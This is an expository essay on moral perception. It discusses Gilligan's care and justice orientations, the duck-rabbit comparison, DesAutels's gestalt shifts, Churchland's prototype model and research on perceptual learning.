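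The shoelace example is not a strong objection on its own, since the rule about promises explains why the shoelaces matter. The example of the tired man is a better objection because it shows that having a rule is different from noticing when it applies. The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example presumably believed all along that one should be fair to people, but she had to see that she was being unfair to her son's wife before she could apply that rule to her. Tsu also follows John McDowell in thinking that a person can be sensitive to what matters without rules.

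### Experiments on detecting moral words

Psychologists have tested whether moral content reaches awareness more easily than other content. In *The moral pop-out effect*, Gantman and Van Bavel (2014) showed people strings of letters and asked whether each was a word. Some of the words related to morality, such as "justice", "victim", "hero" and "evil", while others did not but were similar in length and equally common in English. Each string appeared for only 40 to 50 milliseconds, close to the limit of what people can consciously see, and a second image immediately replaced it so that no trace remained on the retina.

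Participants identified the moral words more often and more quickly than the other words. *Morality and perception speed*, a summary by Bownds (2014), reports that people could identify moral words after 40 milliseconds but needed another 10 for the rest. The moral words were also more emotionally charged, extreme and arousing, but Vance and Werner report that these differences did not fully explain the effect.

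Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas?*, explain the advantage for moral words by memory. Reading a word makes related words easier to recognise for a short time, so people recognise "nurse" faster after "doctor". The moral words were related to each other, but the comparison words were not. Someone who had just read "victim" may therefore have found "justice" easier to recognise because the two words are associated, not because "justice" is a moral word. If this is right, any list of related words should show the same advantage. Firestone and Scholl found the same advantage in similar experiments with words about fashion and words about transport.

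Gantman and Van Bavel reply that similar results can have different causes. Firestone and Scholl had not randomly assigned participants to the experiments, and they compared the results only by setting them side by side. They also had not reported the figures needed to tell whether moral words became easier to recognise after other moral words. Moral words may also not be associated the way "pilot" and "airport" are, since "kill" and "just" have little in common except that both concern morality.

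These are fair criticisms, so association may not be the whole explanation. But lists about clothes and vehicles produce the same advantage, so the original result is no longer good evidence that morality specially influences what people see. A more useful test would show each participant a single moral word among many unrelated ones. If the advantage remained, associations between moral words could not be the reason. A later experiment that recorded brain activity found the advantage again, but it does not settle the cause. Brain activity differed between words and non-words as early as 200 milliseconds after they appeared. By then the word had been gone for some 150 milliseconds, so memory could have played a part.

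Even if the effect occurs in vision, it concerns words. A person might detect the word "cruelty" on a screen faster than anyone else and still, like John on the subway, fail to notice that the woman next to him is uncomfortable.

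## Care and justice as two ways of seeing one situation

Two people can notice the same facts about a situation and still disagree about what kind of moral problem it is. The psychologist Carol Gilligan thinks this happens because people can organise a moral problem around either fairness and rights or needs and relationships. In *Moral orientation and moral development* (1987), she compares this to seeing an ambiguous drawing, such as one that looks like either a vase or two faces. Viewers see the drawing in only one way at first. Even after seeing it both ways, they often find one more compelling and may be tempted to think it is the right one.

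Gilligan had worked at Harvard with Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that moral thinking matures in stages towards principles of justice. He tested people with dilemmas such as one about Heinz, who cannot afford the overpriced drug that would save his sick wife. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* describes two children's answers. Jake reasons, rather as if solving a maths problem, that the right to life outweighs the right to property, so Heinz should steal the drug. Amy says he should not, because he might go to prison and leave his wife in a new predicament, and she is confident that the druggist would help if someone explained the situation to him. Gilligan thought that Amy's way of thinking was as legitimate as Jake's, and that Kohlberg's theory did not properly account for it.

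She called the two approaches the justice orientation and the care orientation. In *The 'Voice of Care'*, Carse (1991) explains that a person with the justice orientation takes an impartial point of view and derives her judgement from general principles, while a person with the care orientation relies on empathy and close attention to the particular people involved.

Suppose Mia and Tom are friends who share a flat and have agreed to take turns cleaning it. Tom has missed his last four turns. His father is ill, and Tom spends most weekends at the hospital but has said little about it.

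Mia may see this as a question about what Tom owes her, since she has kept their agreement and he has not. His father's illness matters because it may excuse him, so she asks whether she would expect the same allowance in his place. She might conclude that he can skip this month but should make up the turns later.

Or she may see a friend who is struggling and a friendship under strain. The missed turns matter mostly as a sign of how badly Tom is coping. His silence now looks like reluctance to burden her rather than a failure to ask permission. She asks what he needs, and how much she can do for him without coming to resent it. She might decide to ask about his father before she says anything about the cleaning.

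The facts are the same in both descriptions but have different roles. Mia may clean the flat herself this weekend either way, so her decision would not necessarily show how she saw the problem.

### Evidence that people favour one orientation

In *Two Moral Orientations* (1988), Gilligan and Jane Attanucci analysed how 80 people described moral conflicts in their own lives. Most people raised considerations of both care and justice, but about two-thirds focused on one, meaning at least three-quarters of the considerations they raised were of that kind. Of the men who did so, all but one focused on justice. Roughly a third of the women focused on care, a third on justice, and the rest on neither.

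The three-quarters rule is a fairly loose test of whether someone concentrates on justice or care. A person who raised six considerations about justice and two about care would count as concentrating on justice, even though she plainly saw that care mattered too.

Kay Johnston, a member of Gilligan's group, asked 60 children aged 11 and 15 to solve the problems in two fables. In one, some moles let a porcupine share their burrow for the winter, but his quills hurt them and he refuses to leave. A child might appeal to a rule, such as that the burrow belongs to the moles, or look for an arrangement that suits everyone, such as wrapping the porcupine in a blanket. When Johnston asked whether there was another way to solve the problem, about half the children switched orientation without further help, and others did so after a hint. Flanagan and Jackson write in *Justice, care, and gender* (reprinted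 in Larrabee's *An Ethic of Care*, 1993) that all of them still believed their preferred orientation gave the most defensible solution.

This fits the comparison with an ambiguous drawing quite well. The children usually started with one way of seeing the problem, could often find the other when asked, and still preferred one of them. It also shows that people who favour one orientation may be able to use the other.

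The difference between men and women is smaller than the 1988 study suggests. Jaffee and Hyde, in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (2000), combined the existing research and found that women scored higher on care by 0.28 standard deviations, and men higher on justice by 0.19. If scores follow bell curves, the average woman scores higher on care than about 61 per cent of men, and the average man scores higher on justice than about 58 per cent of women. Results varied between studies, and the study features that Jaffee and Hyde examined explained only 16 or 17 per cent of the variation. *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* (2011), which combined 19 studies of a related ability, found that women scored higher by a similarly small 0.25 standard deviations.

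The kind of problem also affects which orientation people use. Flanagan and Jackson report that the Heinz dilemma and others like it draw the most justice responses from both sexes. People talk more about justice when responding to stories about inequality, and more about care when responding to stories about attachment. Gilligan and Attanucci let people choose their own conflicts, so men and women may have chosen different kinds of problem, which could explain part of the difference in their answers.

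Even if men and women used the care and justice orientations equally often, the two could still be distinct, each giving a different view of the same problem.

### How people see reversible figures

Psychologists call drawings like the vase and faces reversible figures. Another well-known one looks like a duck facing one way or a rabbit facing the other. When a viewer switches from duck to rabbit, the lines on the page stay the same, but the bill becomes a pair of ears.

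Psychologists disagree about what triggers a reversal. One explanation is that reversal is largely automatic, because the visual processes that support the current view tire and the other view takes over. But people have some control over how often a figure reverses, and they get better at reversing it with practice. After seeing an unambiguous drawing of one version, they also tend to see that version in the ambiguous figure. *Enduring Interest in Perceptual Ambiguity Alternating Views of Reversible Figures*, a review of this research, concludes that no single process is likely to explain all the findings, and that sensory and cognitive processes probably interact. It also distinguishes the ability to find two views of a figure from the experience of switching between them.

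Many early experiments may have made reversal look more automatic than it is, because the researchers told participants beforehand that the figures were reversible. When Irvin Rock and his colleagues withheld this information, most people never noticed a reversal. A later experiment found a weaker effect. In *Seeing reversals in ambiguous images* (2014), 190 people looked at six ambiguous and six unambiguous images, and a randomly chosen group of them knew that some were ambiguous. This group was more likely to see reversals, but not all of them saw all six, so knowing about the ambiguity was not enough. It was not necessary either, because for most of the ambiguous images, some of the uninformed viewers also saw a reversal.

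If moral problems are like the duck-rabbit drawing, a person may stay with her first view of a problem only because she does not know there is another. Johnston's question gave the children a hint that there was one. But once a person sees the rabbit, she has no doubt that it fits the lines, whereas Mia might listen to a friend describe Tom as someone who needs help and reply that he is taking advantage of her.

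Gilligan's comparison also depends on people not seeing the duck and the rabbit at once. Kyle Mathewson and a colleague tested a variation with two copies of the drawing side by side (Beckman Institute, 2011). Most people see two ducks or two rabbits, but viewers who imagine that the duck is about to eat the rabbit can see one of each. A follow-up described by the University of Alberta found that the instruction "Imagine a duck beside a rabbit" does not have this effect, because it does not specify which drawing should be which.

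This does not show that anyone can see a single drawing as both animals, but a moral situation has many parts and may be more like the pair of drawings. Mia could see the cleaning as a matter of fairness and Tom's weekends at the hospital as a matter of need, as long as she had some idea of how the two were connected.

### Holding both considerations in view

Flanagan and Jackson agree that Gilligan's comparison is illuminating in some ways. Some people have trouble understanding talk of rights, and others have trouble understanding talk of love, just as some viewers never see the rabbit in the duck-rabbit figure. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate may also see abortion in deeply incompatible ways. But they think the comparison is misleading in two respects.

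Their main objection is that moral deliberation takes time, and a person can bring in as many considerations as she likes. Someone may think that Heinz should steal the drug because the sick woman is his wife, and also that she should have it because anyone's life matters more than a druggist's profit. Mia may likewise decide that Tom needs a rest from cleaning and that it would be unfair for her to do all of it until the summer. Gilligan's own findings include many people who raise both kinds of consideration. *The Wonder of Interpersonal Relationships VIc* quotes her recollection that half of the male medical students who answered Kohlberg's dilemmas did so.

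Gilligan has a good reply to this, because an orientation need not be a list of considerations. In a passage that Carse quotes, she calls the two perspectives "different ways of organizing the basic elements of moral judgment", meaning self, others and the relationship between them. When Mia thinks about what Tom owes her, she treats his father's illness as a possible excuse. When she thinks about their friendship, she treats the agreement as something that helps them live together without resentment. She can therefore mention both the illness and the agreement in the same train of thought while seeing the problem in only one way. If she does take up both perspectives, she may do so in turn, as a viewer can see the duck and then the rabbit.

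However, this reply weakens some of Gilligan's evidence. She and Attanucci classified people by counting the considerations they raised. If people can mention both kinds of consideration while seeing a problem in only one way, the count is a poor guide to how they see it. Johnston's study is more useful because the children proposed complete solutions and then different ones.

It is also not entirely clear how much Gilligan means to claim. According to Flanagan and Jackson, she sometimes treats the orientations as incompatible alternatives, sometimes as complements in tension, and sometimes as parts of a morality that ought to include both. She once called them "fundamentally incompatible", yet in the passage that Carse quotes she denies that they are opposites. The comparison with drawings supports at most the claim that people cannot see a problem in both ways at once. People might still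 consult both perspectives before deciding, and find that both support the same decision.

Gilligan has another reason for thinking care and justice are hard to combine. She traces justice to children's experience of being much weaker than their parents, which gives them an interest in fairness and independence, and care to their deep attachment to their parents, which prepares them for compassion and love. Following the sociologist Nancy Chodorow, she adds that a boy raised mainly by his mother has to separate himself from her more sharply than a girl does. Flanagan and Jackson reply that the two experiences overlap and that nothing forces families to raise children this way. If they are right, some people may find it hard to be both very fair and very caring, but we have no reason to think it impossible.

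Flanagan and Jackson also object that some moral problems suit one orientation better than the other, just as most drawings are not ambiguous. Someone could see the repayment of foreign loans as a question of love between nations, and a mother could see every kindness to her children as something she owed them, but both would seem to be missing something. There may be practical reasons to prefer one view. If, as David Hume thought, sympathy is hard to extend to everyone, people need principles of justice for dealing with strangers they have no feelings for.

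Gilligan can accept that these odd views are worse, since she claims that people can see any moral problem in either way. But she then has to say when one way is better. The agreement would presumably matter more if Tom were a lodger whom Mia barely knew, and his troubles would matter more if he were her brother. Flanagan and Jackson accept that for some problems the two views may be equally good, and even that a person's preferred view may then be the most defensible simply because she prefers it.

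They also doubt that two orientations are enough. The philosopher Charles Taylor has described moral outlooks built on personal integrity, perfection and liberation, which fit neither care nor justice, and courage is also hard to place.

### Attention, attachment and impartiality

*Moral Reasoning as Perception* (1996), an article in the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia*, traces Gilligan's view of moral reasoning to the French philosopher Simone Weil and to Iris Murdoch. Gilligan cites both in *In a Different Voice*, the 1982 book that made her known, as Raid notes. The article argues that understanding Weil and Murdoch better creates serious difficulties for Gilligan. Care and justice do not exclude each other, because a person can be attentive without being attached and impartial without being detached.

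Gilligan thinks that detachment from other people makes us blind or indifferent to their needs, which would be a good reason to think that an impartial person sees less. But Panizza explains in *Attention in Iris Murdoch (1919–1999)* that attention, for Murdoch, is a "just and loving gaze" at an individual, and that it goes with less distortion from self-concern. Attachment can cause such distortion. The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example was jealous, presumably because she was so attached to her son. And a nurse can notice that a patient is frightened even if she has never met him before.

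Impartiality can also involve closeness. A mother can love her three children and still treat them fairly. To be fair, she may need to know them well, because equal help would be unfair if one of them were quietly having a much harder time than the others.

Carse thinks that Gilligan underestimates the tension between the two orientations. Someone who takes impartiality as the mark of morality gives no special weight to her own relationships when working out what morality requires. On this view, it may seem that Mia cannot treat her friendship with Tom as a reason to do more for him. A defender of impartiality can answer that an impartial principle may allow everyone to do more for their friends. Carse accepts that such principles are often useful, but denies that the impartial point of view has any special authority in determining which moral judgements are valid.

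This disagreement is about what justifies moral judgements, and a fair and attentive person can take either side. So the *Hypatia* article seems right that care and justice do not require incompatible qualities in a person. But a person may still be unable to see a problem in both ways at once. In the duck-rabbit drawing, both animals fit the same lines equally well, yet viewers have to switch between them. Peggy DesAutels responds to the dispute by arguing that only some shifts in moral perception are like this, while others do not replace the whole way a person sees a situation.

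## DesAutels's account of gestalt shifts in moral perception

Philosophers who discuss a moral problem usually start from a description of it and ask what the person involved should do. In *Gestalt Shifts in Moral Perception*, DesAutels (1996) objects to taking that description for granted. People can see some drawings in more than one way, and she thinks a moral situation is even less likely than a drawing to have a single, final description.

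In the Heinz dilemma, for example, Amy saw the problem largely as the druggist's failure to understand the wife's situation. A philosopher who starts from the choice between stealing the drug and letting the wife die has already ruled out Amy's description of the problem.

DesAutels can accept that some descriptions may be better than others even if none is final, because her point is that finding a description is part of moral thinking. This seems right, since someone who describes the footbridge case as five lives against one has already made much of the decision.

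DesAutels says that people take in many everyday moral experiences without reflection, but that they also often "reperceive" a situation. The change may be slight, as when they notice an important detail they missed. Mia, whose flatmate Tom has missed his turns at cleaning, might notice that he has been buying all the groceries. The change may also be dramatic, as when she stops asking what Tom owes her and sees him as a friend in trouble. DesAutels thinks gestalt shifts play a significant part in how people work out what is morally salient. She adds that Gilligan and Flanagan argued about the comparison with ambiguous drawings without directly considering what philosophers and psychologists had written about perception.

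### Component shifts and framework shifts

DesAutels distinguishes two kinds of gestalt shift. In *Getting our Shift Together*, Maibom and Furlane quote her definition of the more drastic kind, a framework shift. It requires that the person switch from one way of organising "an entire experience" to another, and that the two ways be in some sense incompatible, so that nobody can merge them. The duck-rabbit drawing seems to meet both conditions, since every line belongs first to the duck and then to the rabbit, and no third animal combines the two.

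The other kind, a component shift, does not replace the whole framework. Suppose Mia is asking what Tom owes her, and thinks he is silent about his father to avoid the subject of cleaning. Then it strikes her that he is silent because he is ashamed of letting her down. His silence now counts in his favour, but she is still asking what he owes her. This is presumably a component shift, because one part of the situation has a new meaning within the same framework.

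The distinction lets DesAutels agree with Gilligan about some cases and with Flanagan about others. But a case can meet one condition for a framework shift without meeting the other. Suppose a doctor's mother is admitted to the ward where she works. For an hour the doctor sees everything there as a frightened relative would, and afterwards she combines this view with her professional one. It seems wrong to say that only a component changed, because her whole experience was reorganised. Yet the two views turned out to be compatible. The second condition therefore matters a great deal, and it is much harder to apply to moral situations than to drawings.

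### Prototypes, tasks and analogies

DesAutels asks how far, and under what conditions, people's moral perceptions reorganise in this way. She looks for answers in research on how tasks, metaphors and analogies affect perception, and in connectionism, which models the mind as a network of many simple units. Paul Churchland, who also contributed to the 1996 book containing her chapter, was already applying such models to ethics. His *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues* (1998) uses them to reconstruct people's moral thinking.

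His *An alternative account of moral skill* explains how one such network recognises an emotion in a face. The face produces a pattern of activity across 4,096 units that act as a retina. Each unit has 80 branches leading to the next layer, so the pattern passes through 327,680 connections all at once. Each connection strengthens or weakens its own small part of the signal. This produces a new pattern in the second layer, which stands for a particular emotion, such as happiness. The network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, and no unit contains a rule like "if the corners of the mouth turn up, the person is happy".

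A trained network of this kind tends to produce similar patterns for things in the same category. The typical pattern for a category is its prototype, and the network classifies a new case by matching it to the nearest prototype. On Churchland's view, people recognise cruelty or a broken promise in much the same way, from experience of many examples. They may be unable to say what the examples have in common.

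If people perceive moral situations by matching them to prototypes, they can disagree about a case because they match it to different ones. In *Moral conflict and moral reasoning*, Churchland describes the abortion debate as a contest between the categories "mindless clutch of cells" and "innocent and defenseless person". Each side points out how an early fetus resembles its own prototype and differs from the other side's. He says that people in these arguments try to get their opponents to see the case differently, rather than repeating moral rules and deducing consequences from them.

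These are arguments by analogy, and such an argument might cause a gestalt shift. A metaphor could do the same more quickly. If a friend tells Mia that Tom is drowning, she may start to see his missed turns as signs of distress, though the friend has told her nothing new about the cleaning.

Tasks affect perception by determining what a person is looking for. Maibom and Furlane mention the psychologist Kurt Lewin's observation that food stands out to people who are hungry. They also compare a police officer who sets out to help the community with one who sets out to catch criminals. If both officers see a teenager sitting outside a closed shop at midnight, the first may notice that he has no coat, and the second that he is near the door.

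Prototypes may not explain all of moral thought. Clark (2000), in *Word and Action*, argues that moral thought depends on explicit rules as well as know-how from examples. Churchland largely accepts this in his reply, *Rules, Know-How, and the Future of Moral Cognition*, and says that the language and institutions around us improve what the brain can do without words. This makes the account more plausible, since what one person says often changes how another sees a situation.

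### A toy model

A simple model, which is not DesAutels's own, illustrates how a view could switch suddenly. Suppose Mia scores her situation from 0 to 1 on four features: how much Tom needs help (0.8), how much he depends on her (0.6), how far her rights are at stake (0.7), and how serious his breach of their agreement is (0.5). Her prototype of a care problem scores 1 on need and dependence and 0 on the rest, and her prototype of a justice problem scores the reverse. She sees the situation as whichever prototype is nearer, where distance is the sum of the squared differences between the scores.

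| Feature | Mia's situation | Squared difference from care | Squared difference from justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Dependence | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Rights | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Breach | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 0.94 | 1.34 |
| Total if rights and breach count three times | | 2.42 | 2.02 |

The care prototype is nearer at first, so Mia sees a friend who needs help. Then the landlord asks her to write down who has kept to the agreement. This task makes her pay more attention to rights and breach, and if it triples their weight, the justice prototype becomes nearer, even though the situation's four scores haven't changed.

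A gradual change in weight can cause a sudden shift in what someone sees. The two distances are equal when rights and breach count exactly twice as much as need and dependence. If the weight of rights and breach rises slowly from 1 to 3, Mia sees a care problem until it reaches 2 and a justice problem once it passes 2.

Missing a detail can change how someone sees a problem, just as a task can. Suppose Mia had not realised how much Tom depended on her, and had scored dependence at 0.1. With equal weights, the distances would be 1.59 from care and 0.99 from justice, so she would have seen a justice problem. Once she learned how much he depended on her, she would see a care problem instead. In this model, noticing a detail can therefore change one's whole outlook, although DesAutels contrasts the two.

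The model also bears on whether the two views can merge. Suppose Mia had a third prototype, scoring 1 on all four features, for problems in which a person both needs help and has let someone down. Its distance from her situation is 0.54 with equal weights and 1.22 with the tripled ones, so it is the nearest prototype in both cases. In the model, Mia has to switch between care and justice only because she has no prototype that combines them. If people's moral perception works this way, two views that cannot merge for one person may merge easily for someone with wider experience. A family mediator, for example, may have seen many friends who both needed help and broke agreements.

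The model shows that an inability to combine two views may be due to the person rather than the situation. It is not evidence that people actually have this limitation, because its scores are invented and it always selects a single view.

### Categories without fixed prototypes

The toy model keeps the prototypes fixed and changes only the weights. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, agree that moral judgement is a kind of categorisation, but deny that moral categories have stable prototypes. On their theory, people categorise an act as morally right, morally wrong or not morally relevant by the same process they use to categorise anything else.

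McHugh and colleagues compare the category of wrong behaviour with the category of things to pack in a suitcase. People form the packing category, which might include a toothbrush, when they have to pack, and those who travel often form it more easily. Similarly, each time a person treats some behaviour as wrong, she gets better at doing so, until the judgement is automatic. McHugh and colleagues think this habit makes the category seem stable when it isn't.

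On this theory, context matters because it determines which properties of a thing stand out. In one experiment, people read either that someone used a basketball when a boat sank or that a basketball was well worn. They were faster to confirm that basketballs float after reading the first sentence, which made that fact salient without changing it.

The theory also offers an explanation of why people sometimes insist that an act is wrong but cannot say why. Psychologists call this moral dumbfounding, and it typically happens with harmless taboo acts, such as consensual incest. According to the theory, people learn to call these acts wrong and then change the subject, so they get plenty of practice giving the verdict and almost none explaining it. McHugh and colleagues point out that people also struggle to explain why they would or would not count an imaginary creature as a cat.

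If people form categories afresh in each context, they may not have two fixed frameworks to switch between. Mia's view of Tom could vary in many small ways with what she is doing, and a clean switch from care to justice might be rare. But McHugh and colleagues' theory is about verdicts, and a person can change how she sees a situation without changing her verdict. Mia may judge that it was not wrong for Tom to miss his turns, first because his father's illness excuses him and later because friends should not keep count. McHugh and colleagues would put both judgements in the same category, while DesAutels would distinguish them.

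The experiments on disgust and surroundings are also awkward for a theory in which bodily and situational factors influence categorisation, since a bad smell or a bitter drink had almost no effect on moral verdicts. McHugh and colleagues could answer that context matters when it bears on what a person is trying to do, as a sinking boat does, or that most of the verdicts in those experiments were habitual. Both answers are reasonable, but they make it harder to predict which contexts will change a judgement.

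### Orwell and the man holding up his trousers

Maibom and Furlane use an episode from the Spanish Civil War to illustrate a framework shift. George Orwell, who was fighting the fascists, saw a half-dressed enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He writes that he had come to shoot at "Fascists", but this man was "visibly a fellow creature".

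According to Maibom and Furlane, the man's state of undress made him look vulnerable, vulnerability tends to arouse empathy, and empathy triggered the shift. They say that Orwell could see the man either as a fascist or as a fellow human being, but not as both. They think this shift, rather than reflection, changed what Orwell did.

Orwell himself gives more than one reason for not shooting. He says that he was a poor shot, unlikely to hit a running man at a hundred yards, and that he was thinking mainly about getting back to his trench while the enemy were watching some aeroplanes. The trousers were only part of the reason. He does not say whether he would have held his fire if the man had been ten yards away and the trench safe.

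Orwell also may not have switched between two views of the same scene, as viewers of the duck-rabbit drawing do. He had probably never seen this soldier before the man jumped out of the trench with his trousers already coming down, so he may never have seen him as a mere target. He had a general idea of the people he was there to shoot, and then met someone who did not fit it. The story would be a clear case of a gestalt shift only if Orwell had kept the man in his sights for a while, with his trousers already falling, before seeing him differently.

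DesAutels's second condition raises a further difficulty. Maibom and Furlane argue that the two views are incompatible because a fascist "must be shot" and a fellow human being should not be. But this shows only that the actions were incompatible, since Orwell could not both shoot and hold his fire. A soldier may see an enemy as a fellow human being and still shoot him, with regret. An army medic who treats a wounded enemy also seems to see him as an enemy and a patient at the same time.

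DesAutels requires only that the two ways of organising an experience be incompatible in "some sense", and there are several senses to choose from:

- The views may lead to different actions. This is too weak to make a shift a framework shift, since two people who see a situation in the same way can still disagree about what to do.
- The views may contradict each other. This is too strong, because "it can be seen as a duck" and "it can be seen as a rabbit" are both true of the same drawing.
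- A person may be unable to have both experiences at once. This is the sense in which the duck and the rabbit are incompatible, and the one that fits the definition best.

In the last sense, Orwell may well have had a framework shift. For a moment he may have been unable to see the man as an enemy, even though he knew the man was one. It would not follow that nobody could combine the two views, or that Orwell could not do so later. His account describes the man both as a fellow creature and as a soldier who was presumably carrying a message to an officer. But someone who looks at the duck-rabbit drawing can also describe both animals afterwards, so the description does not settle what Orwell saw at the time.

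### Perception or interpretation

DesAutels uses "moral perception" broadly, for the mental processes by which people pick out what matters morally in a situation. Maibom and Furlane say that they mean moral experience by the term. In the strict sense that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, moral perception involves only sensory experience, such as sight and hearing. Many of DesAutels's gestalt shifts would not count as perception in the strict sense. Mia's view of Tom, for instance, could change while she was lying in bed with her eyes closed. Similarly, one might say that Orwell saw a man with falling trousers and merely interpreted him as a fellow creature.

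Moral shifts do resemble perception in that they can persist despite what a person knows, as the illusion of the two equal lines does. Orwell knew the man was an enemy, but the man still looked to him like a fellow creature. Interpretations are usually easier to give up. If Mia interprets Tom's silence as indifference and then learns that he has lost his voice, she will drop the interpretation at once.

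But emotions can also persist despite a person's beliefs, as when someone fears a spider she knows is harmless. Hutton (2023) argues in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* that emotions can explain "moral conversions" and that attention cannot. Orwell's case fits this view fairly well, since many soldiers could have noticed the trousers and laughed. Maibom and Furlane also give an emotional response a central role, but they think it works by changing how the person experiences the scene.

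They add that imagination builds these experiences, guided by a person's desires, expectations and general outlook. Ratajczyk (2023), in *Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension*, similarly treats moral perception as an imaginative grasp of reality, whereas the usual view is that it registers properties such as wrongness. This helps explain how people can perceive what they cannot literally see, such as how a situation feels to someone else. But imagination can also supply things that are not there. Maibom and Furlane accept that someone who tries to empathise with a pig in a feedlot will get some of its experience wrong, but they think the attempt can still lead her to see that the pig matters morally.

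DesAutels's account requires only that moral shifts affect what a person starts reasoning from, and they can do this whether they are visual perceptions, emotions or quick interpretations. The type of shift matters more when deciding whether it is evidence, because Orwell's interpretation of the man may only reflect what he already believed about enemies.

### Concrete and abstract perceivers

If people can organise the same situation differently, some may also be better at noticing certain kinds of moral feature. In *Psychologies of Moral Perceivers*, DesAutels (1998) argues that people use at least two different abilities to find what is morally salient. One is the kind of analytic thinking used to solve abstract problems, and the other is a more basic, bodily response to the fine detail of a concrete situation. She calls people who are good at the first and tend to rely on it abstract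 moral perceivers, and those who are good at the second and tend to rely on it concrete moral perceivers. Abstract moral perceivers use theories that they can state.

An abstract perceiver might read a new pension rule and see at once that it penalises people who have taken time off to raise children. A concrete perceiver might miss this when reading the same rule, but realise from a colleague's short answers at lunch that he is upset. Neither has to be worse at moral reasoning, since each can start reasoning only once something strikes her as mattering.

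The distinction between concrete and abstract perceivers differs from the distinction between care and justice. A child who notices that his brother's slice of cake is slightly larger perceives unfairness in a concrete detail. Someone who applies a theory of care to decide how a hospital should treat relatives is thinking abstractly.

DesAutels bases the distinction between concrete and abstract perceivers on evidence from cognitive science that each ability can exist without the other, and that one person may have developed them to very different degrees. This would explain how someone could publish excellent work in ethics and be oblivious at home. But the evidence does not establish that most people belong to one type or the other. Swimming and running are separate abilities too, and people who are good at one are often fairly good at the other. To show that there are two types of perceiver,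 researchers would have to measure both abilities in many people and find that most had one without the other. Without such a finding, "concrete" and "abstract" are better understood as the ends of a range.

### The framing problem

In *Moral Perception and Responsiveness*, DesAutels (2012) notes that experiments on moral judgement usually rely on written cases. She contrasts them with the work of social psychologists such as Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett, who put people in real situations and found that their surroundings strongly influenced what they perceived and did. She says philosophers have said little about how people should decide that a situation is a moral one, work out what is relevant to it, and compensate for biases they may not know they have.

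DesAutels uses the term "framing problem" for the difficulty of picking out what matters in a situation. This problem is related to framing effects but distinct from them. Anyone who reads about a disease in terms of lives saved has let the author pick out what matters.

DesAutels argues that the problem can't be solved by any list of explicit rules drawn up in advance, such as Barbara Herman's rules of moral salience, which are rules about what kinds of thing matter morally. Everyday perception happens in real time, and people can't always consciously control what they perceive. Churchland similarly argues that no biological creature could find and apply the relevant rules, out of the countless rules it has, fast enough. A person who knew 1,000 rules and could check ten every second would need 100 seconds to go through them all, and by then the woman with the heavy bags might have got off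 the train.

She could save time with a further rule about which rules to check. But then she would have to recognise when that rule applied, which is the original problem again. A brain might instead compare a situation at once with everything it has learned, much as Churchland's network sends a face through all its connections together. That would be fast enough, but the network does not contain explicit rules.

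Herman could agree with all this. She says that people acquire rules of salience before they start to deliberate, so she can treat the rules as a description of what a well brought-up person is sensitive to. Such a person does not have to consult them on the train. This seems a good reply to the argument about time, but it makes the rules much less useful as advice, because someone who keeps failing to notice other passengers' discomfort will not be helped by a description of people who notice it.

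The lack of conscious control is a problem even for people with good principles. A teacher may sincerely believe in treating all her pupils equally and still see the same joke as lively from one boy and insolent from another. If she is unaware of this, she cannot use her principle to correct it. DesAutels therefore looks for ways to bring people's perceptions into line with the moral commitments they consciously hold. Given the limits she describes, people would have to do most of this work before or after the moment of perception. The teacher cannot decide to see the second boy differently, but she could write down each joke before looking at who made it.

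Such methods might make people's perceptions match their commitments, but sometimes the commitment should change instead. A man brought up to despise foreigners may see a foreign neighbour as kind, and he would become a worse person if he trained himself not to. Orwell was committed both to fighting fascism and to treating people humanely, so he could not have decided how to see the man with the trousers by matching his perception to his commitments.

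## Whether moral perception can be trained

John, the subway passenger who did not notice a woman's discomfort, presumably already thinks that healthy people should give up their seats to those who need them. He just has to notice who needs one. Suppose he takes a course meant to make him more perceptive, and a week later he offers a woman his seat. The course may have worked, or he may have resolved to offer his seat to whoever is standing nearest, whether or not they look tired. In the second case, his behaviour would have changed without any change in what he notices.

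### Signs that perception has changed

Better evidence would be that John notices the woman's discomfort without anyone telling him to look for it, and soon enough to help before she gets off. He should also notice discomfort in situations the course did not cover, such as when a colleague goes quiet in a meeting, and he should still do so months later. None of these signs is enough on its own, since someone who heard an hour ago that commuters are often exhausted may notice tired people at once but stop noticing them by the weekend.

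John must also avoid seeing distress where there is none. Suppose he watches 20 short scenes, 10 of which show someone in distress. Before the course, he reports distress in 4 of those 10 and in 1 of the other 10. Afterwards, he reports it in 8 of those 10 and in 5 of the other 10. He now spots twice as many people in distress, but he judges 13 of the 20 scenes correctly both times (4 + 9 before, 8 + 5 after). The course may only have made him readier to say that someone is in distress.

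### How practice changes what people perceive

Perceptual learning is a lasting improvement in perception that comes from practice. Jennifer Wright gives many examples in an essay in the *Review Journal of Political Philosophy* (2007, ed. Wisnewski). Expert radiologists move their eyes over an X-ray much more efficiently than novices and diagnose it more accurately. Experienced birdwatchers recognise a species at a glance, while beginners work through its markings one by one. Expert wine tasters depend on refined senses of smell and taste.

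Practice helps partly by directing attention to the features that matter. Chicken sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks into males and females, find it hard to explain how they do it. Their skill is difficult to acquire, although everyone learns to recognise other kinds of object without trying. Horsey (2002) attributes this difference to people's inbuilt tendencies to attend to the telling features of some things but not others. Nothing naturally draws our attention to a chick's telling features, so a trainer has to do it.

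Practice can also make people better at detecting small differences. *Do Experts Really Perceive the World Differently from Non-Experts?*, an online essay, describes an experiment by Furmanski, Schluppeck and Engel (2004), who trained people to detect a very faint pattern set at 45 degrees. After the training, brain scans showed more activity than before in the primary visual cortex, which handles an early stage of visual processing, but only when people looked at the pattern they had practised on.

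Finally, people learn to group parts into larger units. Chess masters who see a position for a few seconds can set it up again from memory, because they see familiar groups of pieces. According to Wright, they do no better than novices when the pieces are arranged in a way that would not occur in a real game.

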